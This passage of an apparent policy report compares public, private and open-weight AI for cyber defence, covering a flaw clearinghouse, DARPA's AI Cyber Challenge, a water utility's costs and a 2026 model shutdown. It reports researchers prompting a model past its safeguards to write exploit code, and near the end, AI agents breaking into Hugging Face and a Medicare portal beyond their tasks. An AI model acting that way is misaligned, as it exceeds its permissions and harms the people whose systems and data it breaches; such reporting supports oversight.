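Extending the window to 90 days would have limited benefit. The team could search more software, but the repairs would still take 30 weeks. Software makers would also have to wait longer for the model, and their patches protect far more hospitals than a federal team can. As the order stands, the window mostly serves to inform central agencies. The choice of trusted partners matters more to a hospital, particularly if they include the companies that make its equipment.

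The order provided no new money for CISA's work with rural hospitals and local utilities. It had officials look for existing grants that could go to people developing AI that detects flaws, although flaws are already being found much faster than they are fixed.

### Gold Eagle

The order also gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 30 days to form a clearinghouse, which the government named Gold Eagle, for flaws that AI finds. AI developers and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The clearinghouse is meant to stop several teams from scanning the same software, check that reported flaws are real, decide which are urgent, and coordinate the patches.

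Katie Moussouris, an expert on reporting software flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that checking reports and removing duplicates before they reach maintainers would "convert AI noise into defensive signal", if the government does it well. Other experts thought officials had oversold the project. In mid-August, most public information about it still came from the order.

If open-source flaws continued to be reported and repaired at the rates seen between May and November, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would have to remove 85 percent of Anthropic's reports to stop the backlog from growing. Duplicates and false alarms are unlikely to make up that large a share, so it would also have to increase the number of repairs, for example by sending maintainers tested patches with the reports.

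It also needs companies to share what they find. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that Gold Eagle's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to do so. Companies may hesitate partly because the NSA is involved, and an agency that spies on foreign computers can exploit a flaw that nobody has patched.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US government had already paid for tools that both find flaws and write patches. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025 and offered $29.5 million in prizes. Each team had to build a "cyber reasoning system", a program that finds and repairs flaws in other programs without human help.

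A typical system combined a language model with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. The model read the code and suggested inputs likely to reach a weak spot. A crash proved that the flaw was real. The model then wrote a patch, and the system reran the same input and the program's normal tests to check that the patch worked and broke nothing else.

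For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source software. DARPA reported that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted and supplied patches for 11 of these. The teams found 77 percent of the planted flaws in the final, up from 37 percent in the semi-final a year earlier.

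These are good results for a modest public programme, although they combine seven systems, and each did worse on its own. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. A patch that passes automatic tests still needs a maintainer willing to accept it, and Anthropic's reports are piling up waiting for maintainers.

The finalists had to release their systems as open source, so anyone can now use and adapt them. The systems still need a language model, and the teams mostly used commercial ones, with credits that AI companies donated. But a user can in principle replace the model with a newer one and keep the rest of the system, so these publicly funded systems should lose value more slowly than a public model would.

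Getting people to use the systems has been harder than building them. The teams designed them for the competition's generous cloud budget, and an ordinary maintainer has neither the computers nor the time to set one up. Trail of Bits, the security company that came second, released a version of its system that runs on a laptop. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that got their technology into software used by critical infrastructure. After the launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt were still recommending that CISA consider these systems for the government's own software, which suggests that the systems were not yet in routine federal use.

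### A small water utility

None of these tools would be much use on its own to a water utility that serves a town of 6,000 people and has four operators, no security staff, and a contractor who looks after the computers one day a week. Axios reported in August that someone had attacked American water systems with a program that AI had apparently written.

Daybreak gives priority to water systems, so the utility has a good chance of qualifying, but someone has to apply. Security Arsenal, a security company's blog, advises applicants to start by listing their office computers, control equipment, remote connections and existing logs. A model can tidy up the list, but someone has to walk round the plant to make it, because an old pump controller may not appear in any record. The utility could instead go through a company that manages security for many small customers, a route OpenAI's April plan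 favours. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that this makes such companies responsible for more of the oversight, and attackers already abuse these companies' remote-management tools. A public programme could enrol every small utility automatically and send someone to make the list.

**Scanning.** CISA already offers a free service that checks which of an organisation's machines are exposed to the internet. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends using this and other direct public services as a pattern for AI-based ones. A frontier model could also review the utility's settings and scripts, but not the controller's source code, which only the supplier has. Someone also has to supervise the scans, because a careless one can crash old control equipment.

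The scan might produce 40 findings. The model can group them and explain each one, but the operators have to prioritise them because only they know which pump supplies the town's clinic. In this example, they decide that the worst problem is a controller that anyone on the internet can reach.

**Repair.** The contractor disconnects the controller from the internet the same day, without needing a patch or an AI model. Updating the office computers takes longer. The supplier no longer patches the controller, so the utility has to replace it, but must wait for a season when demand for water is low. Until then, the contractor can put the old controller on a separate network. This is the kind of temporary measure that Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want AI systems to recommend.

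**Recovery.** An attacker may still get in, so the utility saves copies of the controller's settings somewhere safe and practises running the pumps by hand. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), written by Estonian officials, company managers and academics, treats recovery as central. Its plan starts by choosing the services that must not fail, so that a successful attack on something else does limited damage. It does not aim to make a country invulnerable. For a town, clean water would be near the top of the list of services to protect.

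This table gives invented but plausible costs for the five steps, with labour at $100 an hour:

| Step | Hours of work | Labour and equipment | Use of a small AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 30 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Scanning | 10 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Prioritising | 20 | $2,000 | $100 |
| Repair | 80 | $38,000, including a $30,000 controller | $200 |
| Recovery | 60 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Total | 200 | $50,000 | $500 |

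The model accounts for about 1 percent of the bill. If the utility used Mythos at 25 times the price, the model would cost $12,500, or a fifth of the new total. Free access to an expensive model would therefore help, but the utility would still need $50,000 for everything else. Helping 10,000 such utilities would cost about $500 million, nearly all of it for labour and equipment. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls on Congress to provide money for local utilities and other vulnerable groups.

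Even with funding, finding the staff would take time. The work for 10,000 utilities comes to 2 million hours, or a year's work for 1,250 engineers at 1,600 hours each. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that training people for such jobs could take years, and suggest a national service scheme like AmeriCorps, which places Americans in community projects. A closer precedent is the "circuit riders" whom the US Department of Agriculture pays to travel between rural water systems and help with technical problems. Circuit riders already know the plants and the operators, so teaching some of them basic security may be quicker than teaching security experts how water systems work.

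The real number of hours could be half the estimate here or several times higher. The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit running OpenAI's pilot with state and local defenders, plans to publish guidance and lessons from the pilot. If it also published how many hours and how much money each water system spent on repairs, governments could work out how many engineers to hire.

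## Who gets access under public, private and open-weight AI?

An engineer who visits a small water utility still needs a model to review the utility's settings and explain the findings. The utility can buy access from a company, run an open-weight model on a machine it controls, or use a service from a public body. These options overlap, since Apertus is a public model that anyone can download and USAi is a public gateway to commercial models. Each option lets different people decide who may use the model and when users may lose access.

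| | Proprietary service | Open-weight model on the user's own machines | Public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Often free for basic use, then a subscription or a charge per token | Free weights, but the user pays for hardware and staff | Free or subsidised while the budget lasts |
| Eligibility | Anyone the company and its government allow | Anyone with suitable machines | Whoever the programme's rules favour, so far mostly researchers |
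| Capability | The best available | Months behind the best | Further behind for models built from scratch, though a gateway can offer commercial ones |
| Language coverage | Broad, but the company sets the priorities | Varies, and users can add languages | Often includes languages with few paying customers |
| Freedom to adapt | Only what the owner permits | Almost complete, subject to the licence | Complete for a model like Apertus, small for a chat service |
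| Privacy | The company receives the data and sets the terms | Data can stay in the building | Depends on who runs the servers |
| Reliability of supply | The company or its government can withdraw the model | Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, but new versions may stop | Depends on public funding, political support and imported chips |

Public models have less of an advantage in languages than it appears. Even Apertus, with its emphasis on many languages, trailed Meta's Llama on regional knowledge. Public money may do more good if spent on text and speech data in neglected languages, because all developers, including companies, can then train on it.

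Privacy terms can change with a new model. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5, released in June 2026, to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. According to InfoQ (2026), Microsoft removed Fable 5 from its own staff's Copilot options because the company's standard allows no data retention. Microsoft continued to sell the model to customers. A hospital with a similar rule for patient records would also have had to withhold the model from its staff.

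### What companies already provide

Companies' AI services reach far more people than any public programme. More than a billion people use AI, most of them through these services and many without paying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published three days after the model's release, describes it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The Public AI Inference Utility serves thousands a day. A nurse who wants help with a letter can open a free chatbot immediately, but a researcher who wants time on Isambard-AI has to write a proposal and review other people's.

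Providers do not promise to keep their free and cheap tiers. When Fable 5 returned in July after the shutdown described below, subscribers on several plans could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for one week, after which they had to buy credits. Such changes are normal commercial behaviour and matter little to someone tidying meeting notes, but a school or clinic cannot plan a service around access that may change this way.

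A government can fix the terms for longer by buying subscriptions in bulk. In 2025, Estonia agreed with OpenAI to give secondary-school pupils ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for education, starting with about 20,000 pupils. The state gets a good model without building or hosting anything, and pupils whose parents would not pay get the same tool as everyone else. However, the state still depends on the supplier and pays for pupils who never log in.

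How much that matters follows from a simple sum:

**Cost per regular user = price per eligible person ÷ share who use it regularly**

Suppose a government pays $2 a month for every resident (an invented price). If half of them use the service regularly, each regular user costs $4 a month. If only one in ten does, each costs $20, and the government might do better to give vouchers to people who ask for them. The number of people entitled to an account is a poor guide to the number who benefit, so a government should insist on a contract that gives it usage figures and preferably lowers the bill when use falls.

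### Open weights still need hardware and skill

Nobody has to apply for access to an open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so a health ministry in a poor country can download them as freely as a bank in London. But the original Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits each. That is slightly more than the combined memory of the ten chips in the Portuguese chatbot's load test. To run the model, the ministry would need hardware with enough memory and someone who can keep the servers running.

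Such a ministry needs what the United Nations and development banks call a digital public good, which is open software, data or content that meets certain safeguards and helps towards the UN's development goals. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies these goods, so that a government can reuse, for example, a health records system that another country has already tested. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked what an AI system would have to do to qualify. Their study, for the United Nations University with funding from the Asian Development Bank, combined a literature review with interviews, a workshop and a survey of 37 people from richer and poorer countries.

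Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector, writes in the foreword that the alliance has not yet recognised any AI system under its standard. He says the word "open" tends to blur permission to use a system with the ability to benefit from it. A licence gives permission, but the ability to benefit also depends on data, computing power and expertise, which are concentrated elsewhere. The bank's officials note that the existing standard was developed around software code, while an AI system also includes weights and training data. They say that requiring developers to publish all of these could make misuse easier or expose private information.

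Stinckwich and colleagues treat openness as a matter of degree and would measure it with an existing scale, the Model Openness Framework. Their other recommendations mostly concern what happens after a model is downloaded. They want a strategy for public-interest computing that covers running models as well as building and adapting them, and they would fund training data in local languages. They also want countries to develop the ability to test and audit a system before adopting it, because a model that helps the public in one country may not help it in another. They would tie funding and renewal to regular reports of results, so that a useless system could not keep its support for years because it had once earned a certificate.

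The survey records the informed opinions of 37 people, so it cannot show how many ministries lack servers or what they would do with them. But the recommendation about running models fits the British and Swiss experience, where public money paid for research and training long before anyone planned for daily use. A poorer country that did the same would have a certified model but no servers to run it on.

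Through its IndiaAI programme, India's government pays up to 40 percent of what approved start-ups, universities, students and public bodies spend on renting privately owned chips. By late 2025, the government said the programme offered more than 38,000 GPUs at an average of about 65 rupees an hour, or roughly 75 American cents.

At that rate, a server with eight chips would cost 520 rupees an hour, or about 4.6 million rupees (a little over $50,000) a year. The $20-an-hour server in the earlier example would cost $175,200 a year. This comparison somewhat overstates India's price advantage, because 65 rupees is an average over many kinds of chip and the best ones cost more. Still, a saving of this size could determine whether a start-up or a university laboratory can adapt a model for Tamil or Marathi.

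The scheme helps people who already know how to use a GPU. A rural clinic has neither that knowledge nor $50,000, so it would benefit only if a state health department or a company used the cheap computing to build a service and then paid to keep it running. A poorer and smaller country would also struggle to copy the scheme, which requires private data centres to subsidise.

### How Fable 5 disappeared

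Most comparisons of reliability rest on imagined emergencies. June 2026 supplied a real one.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The researchers' report reached the US government.

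On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic under export-control law to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

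Anthropic objected that the order gave no details and that the weakness was narrow. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it worked through the evidence with Amazon and the government, which lifted the controls.

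The models came back in stages. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter described by Fortune (2026). All of these partners were American. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable. It had an extra filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

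### Which public bodies lost access?

The clearest European case is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which lost its offer of access before access began. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that Anthropic had invited the agency to join Glasswing and that Commission officials had flown to San Francisco in late May to negotiate terms. ENISA then told reporters that Anthropic had withdrawn the offer, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*.

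Other reports contradict this. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of 2 June that ENISA and NATO already had access to Glasswing's model. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) later listed both among the organisations cut off. ENISA's own account of its access is more reliable than these reports. NATO may well have lost some access, but the evidence is thin.

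American public bodies were also affected. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report that more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, had clearance to regain access to Mythos 5 first. Some Glasswing members kept working with the older Mythos Preview because the order did not name it. The security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco confirmed they still had it.

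Everyone in Britain lost access to Fable 5. The AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but that gave the British government no say in what happened next.

### The British and European response

Downing Street officials called contacts in Washington to ask for an exemption, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*. They had little success. One source said there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, and American officials indicated that any relief would probably apply to all countries together. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the country should treat this threat to its sovereignty as seriously as any other and build more of its own AI.

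The European Commission also opened talks with the White House. A spokesperson said the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty and that security measures should not discriminate against partners. French politicians from the far right to the far left also called for more technological sovereignty, and several wanted more support for Mistral, the French AI company. On 7 July, the European Commission (2026) published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. The plan is meant to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models and to create a regular route to secure access, according to *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* by the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank on transatlantic relations.

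ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, about eleven weeks after the first American organisations regained access. But it had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. From August, the EU's AI Act gave the Commission powers to demand access, but nobody has said whether those powers helped ENISA get Mythos 5.

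Even Britain, a close ally with a respected testing institute, had access to new American models only as long as Washington agreed, and that access was soon in doubt again. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with British testers until American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). By mid-October it had dropped the request, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

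### Three readings of the shutdown

Narayan and the French politicians took the shutdown as proof that their countries need sovereign AI. They were right about dependence, since two of the closest American allies could do nothing except ask. Ending that dependence would be harder. Replacing Mythos 5 would take a frontier model, and Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund is about half of one percent of the $125 billion that Meta planned to invest in 2026. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) gives the Meta figure and adds that Meta's models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

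Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks many Europeans misread what happened. In *The Anthropic episode*, an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP, he argues that the government wanted to stop a model it considered unsafe and used the only legal tool available. American law doesn't let the government recall an AI model the way regulators can recall a drug. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering production than to banning a product. Export controls can take effect at once, but they work by restricting foreigners.

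On this account, the nationality wording came from the statute and was never aimed at Europe. Christakis notes that officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for everyone. He also criticises the nationality rule because it keeps out a French engineer who protects hospitals, but not an American criminal.

His legal argument is persuasive, and so is his point that the models were as unavailable in Chicago as in Paris from 12 to 26 June. But the way access returned complicates his argument, because the government made its first exceptions for Americans and ENISA waited until September. This suggests that when permission is scarce, as with other shortages, foreigners get it last, though it doesn't show a plan to harm Europe. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute,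 warns that G7 talks about "trusted partners" could extend this pattern, giving access to allies but not to most other countries, including nearly all the poorer ones.

In *US Access Ban on Anthropic's Fable/Mythos 5*, Anselm Küsters of cep, a German think tank, draws a more limited lesson than the politicians did. He calls self-sufficiency unrealistic and asks for credible alternatives, including competitive open-weight models. He also judges the government's motive more harshly than Christakis does. He argues that every leading model has weaknesses like those Amazon found, so a government that punishes only one company for them is using a political tool.

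Küsters also worries that disappointed users will switch to Chinese models, which are often the strongest open-weight ones. A hospital that does so avoids American export orders but takes on a model with undisclosed training data and possibly built-in censorship. The German Marshall Fund takes a similar position on sovereignty, and expects Europe to move national security data onto its own systems first and leave most commercial work on American ones.

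Christakis and the sovereignty camp disagree about what Washington intended, but both say that the dependence is real. A hospital preparing for the next shutdown needs another AI system it can run, whether or not the last shutdown was malicious.

### Which fallback would have worked that month?

Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, expected little short-term damage to Europe, because most work could be done without Anthropic's best model and European governments had not yet built American AI deeply into their services. The table applies this reasoning to a European hospital between 12 June and 1 July.

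| Fallback | Usable during the shutdown? | Who could still take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's older model | Yes, with the same account | Anthropic or the US government |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Yes, with a contract in place | OpenAI or the US government |
| Kimi K2.7 or a similar open-weight model | Yes, with large servers or a willing host | Nobody, if the hospital had its own copy and machines |
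| Apertus | Yes for translation and simple drafting, no for finding software flaws | Nobody, on the same condition |
| Mythos Preview | Only for existing Glasswing partners | Anthropic or the US government |

The easiest fallback was Anthropic's own previous model. A hospital that had tested its patient summaries on Opus 4.8 and not yet switched to the newer model would not have noticed the shutdown. Greenberg Traurig warns in particular about software that moves to a supplier's newest model automatically. A hospital can avoid this for free by choosing when to upgrade.

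A second American supplier would have protected the hospital from a quarrel between Anthropic and the government, but the government could still restrict both suppliers at once. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Specialist security work was the exception, because no public or open-weight model could have replaced Mythos 5 there. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 in finding the flaws in Amazon's report, but those flaws were simple, so the result does not show that it could match Mythos 5 on a hard target. Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior security experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. ENISA's practical substitute was a rival company's model. *Anthropic gives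 EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency had received OpenAI's security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, before Anthropic's arrived.

All of these fallbacks take preparation. Before an organisation moves to another model, Greenberg Traurig advises it to check its data rules, its promises to customers and whether the new model does the job. A hospital that started these checks on 13 June might well not have finished them before Fable 5 was back.

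A hospital can prepare a fallback without keeping a server running all year. It can test an open-weight model in advance, keep a copy of the weights, and arrange the right to rent a server at short notice. At $20 an hour, running the fallback only for the 19 days would have cost about $9,100, against $175,200 for a full year. The rental agreement has to be firm, because in a real shutdown every other customer would be looking for servers too. A public body could make these preparations for a whole group of hospitals without training any model itself.

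### Public systems need permission too

A publicly owned service would have kept running in June, but it would still have been exposed to US export policy. Isambard-AI and the Swiss national supercomputer both use Nvidia chips, and the United States has restricted chip exports before. Shamir cites the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which put western European countries in a more favoured group than much of eastern Europe. An order restricting chip exports would take effect more slowly than the order Anthropic received, because installed machines would keep working, but it would make them harder to replace or expand.

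Shamir suggests that Europe build data centres that American AI companies need, which would give the companies and their government a reason not to cut Europe off. A reader of the article objected that the June order applied to the company wherever its machines were. It even covered foreign staff at Anthropic's American offices. Public services that rent from American clouds are exposed in the same way. Amazon's servers in Zurich kept the Inference Utility's data inside Switzerland, but Amazon is still subject to American law. Hosting has some value because it might make the American government hesitate to cut off access, but it cannot make a hosted model sovereign.

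A public service also needs the consent of its own government. British rules already allow ministers to pause projects on the national AI machines for urgent national needs, and a new government could close a chat service or let its funding lapse. A British hospital is probably still better off depending on the British government than on the American one, because it can complain to a minister and its patients can vote. A Portuguese clinic that relied on donated servers in Germany or Australia would have neither form of influence over those governments.

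## How do public, private and open-weight AI compare on safety?

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 worldwide in June because it had kept the weights. The Swiss team could not do the same with Apertus, because anyone can download and keep a copy. A hospital that fears losing its AI service may prefer a model that nobody can withdraw, but criminals could also keep using such a model if it turned out to be good at helping them.

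### Who runs the model, and who has the weights?

Who runs a model and whether its developer publishes the weights are separate questions, which arguments about the safety of public AI often confuse. Public bodies and companies can each keep a model closed or publish its weights. For example, USAi gives American officials access to companies' closed models, while Swiss public universities published the weights of Apertus and the private company Moonshot published those of Kimi K2.

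For most kinds of safety, whether a model's weights are published matters more than who owns it. The Public AI Inference Utility can watch for abuse on its own website and block people there, but anyone it blocks can download the open-weight model Apertus and run it elsewhere.

| | Company runs its own closed model | Public gateway to companies' closed models | Public body runs its own closed model | Anyone runs published weights |
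|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ChatGPT | USAi | No known example at the frontier | Kimi K2, Apertus |
| Preventing misuse | Refusals, user checks and bans, all imperfect | The same, plus the agency's own rules | The same, if it has the staff | Only what training built in, which users can remove |
| Monitoring | The company can see how people use it | The agency and perhaps the supplier can | The public body can | Nobody can see all the use |
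| Withdrawal after release | Immediate | Immediate, by either party | Immediate | Impossible |
| Protecting weights from theft | Varies by company | Depends on the supplier | Depends on the site, which would be a prime target | Nothing left to steal |
| Outside scrutiny | Mostly by the company's permission | Whatever the contract requires | Parliaments and auditors, unless secrecy rules stop them | Anyone with enough computing power can study the model |
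| Accountability for incidents | Clear who is responsible, but disclosure can be slow | Shared between agency and supplier | Ministers and officials have to answer | Unclear once somebody has altered the model |

Closed models are far from secure against misuse. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If each attempt is equally likely to work, each has about a 7 percent chance. If the company noticed the attempts and closed the account after three, the attacker's chance would fall to about 19 percent, until the attacker opened another account. Much of a closed model's safety therefore depends on someone monitoring its use.

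### What happens after a developer publishes the weights?

Anyone who has a model's weights can turn off the filters around it and retrain it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have made thousands of versions of open text models to disable their safeguards. The clearest evidence of harm comes from image models, where altered open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

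Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to illustrate why open-weight models are hard to withdraw. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. When it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b that August, it gave up the ability to withdraw the model in this way. People later downloaded it more than three million times a month.

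Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a harmful open-weight model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual users. Determined users can still find a copy. Ordinary flaws in these models are also harder to repair, because a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, a problem hospitals already have with software patches.

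Government orders also lose most of their force once a model's weights are published. The export controls that took Fable 5 offline in three days would not have affected any copies on other people's machines. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that such controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but accepts that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights.

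### The benefits of open weights

Open weights have well-established benefits for research. Some work on how models function requires access to the weights, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims without asking permission.

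Open models also help defenders. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that defenders can run an open model on their own machines to look for flaws or respond to an attack. A hospital could do this without sending details of its weaknesses to a supplier. The size of this benefit is harder to establish, because attackers can use the same model. The simple flaws that Kimi K2.7 found in June would have been equally useful to a hospital and to someone trying to break into it.

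Whether releasing an open-weight model is worth the risk depends partly on what people can already download. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. But open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same, so withholding gpt-oss would have made little difference to an attacker who could use those instead.

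This comparison, known as marginal risk, can make each release look harmless beside the last one while the total danger grows. If five releases in a row each raised the risk by a hypothetical 10 percent, the overall rise would be 61 percent. The best models in the test, some of them open, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

The gap between open and closed models also affects how much time society has to prepare. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Once open models catch up, attackers have similar capabilities that nobody can monitor.

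Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, partly so that China does not dominate the field. A safer model would protect the schools and clinics that adopt it, but it would do much less to stop attackers, who can pick whichever model suits them.

### Making published models safer

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights has to build safety in beforehand. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, because it is hard to turn a model into an expert on something it never learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later.

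Only countries that train models from scratch, as Switzerland did, can use this method fully. The filtering need not cost much. Casper and colleagues describe one filter that used less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. For the larger Apertus model, that would be under 60,000 GPU-hours, or about £56,000 at the Isambard-AI rate.

However, that method removed many harmless documents, and a different attempt at filtering, for gpt-oss, did not work. Filtering seems to suit biology better than computer security, where defence and attack require much of the same knowledge. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it.

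Developers can also release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models. Their scheme sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish green-zone models with basic precautions, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should hold back red-zone models. Tse and colleagues would draw the lines more strictly for open models than for closed ones, because developers cannot add protection to an open model after release. They would also judge a model by the most dangerous version a skilled team could make from it.

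Z.AI released its own GLM-5.3 in stages. Security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release lets a developer reconsider until it publishes the weights. Z.AI also has a commercial interest in a framework that lets it keep publishing, so an outside body would be a better judge of which zone a model belongs in. *Beyond the binary*, from CFG, the think tank that proposed a CERN for AI, likewise recommends that openness depend on demonstrated safety.

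### What is the companies' record?

Many leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that name dangerous levels of ability and promise specific protections if a model reaches them. These frameworks are partly a substitute for regulation. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report of the same name, notes that the frameworks are voluntary and that companies have to balance thorough testing against releasing models quickly. A company can also set its own thresholds and decide whether its models have reached them.

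In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took control of part of OpenAI's own research computing. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the attack lasted six days. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

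The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, and it was running with reduced safeguards. A framework that applies only when a company releases a model would have come too late, and keeping the weights private did not protect Hugging Face.

OpenAI was slow to recognise what was happening, but moved quickly once it did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw warning signs in late May, but that the leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not understand their significance. OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI identified the connection on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July. It also isolated the model's weights, delayed some training and put more computing into monitoring.

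It took much longer to report an earlier incident in Australia. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from government emails:

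- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident while reviewing old agent activity.
- On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, Services Australia.
- The agency noticed the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of its inbox.
- The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it, while the government's own nine days made up about a tenth.

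Outsiders did examine the Hugging Face case. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and said they had marked any removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions. This is more access than outsiders usually get, but the company could have refused it. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed.

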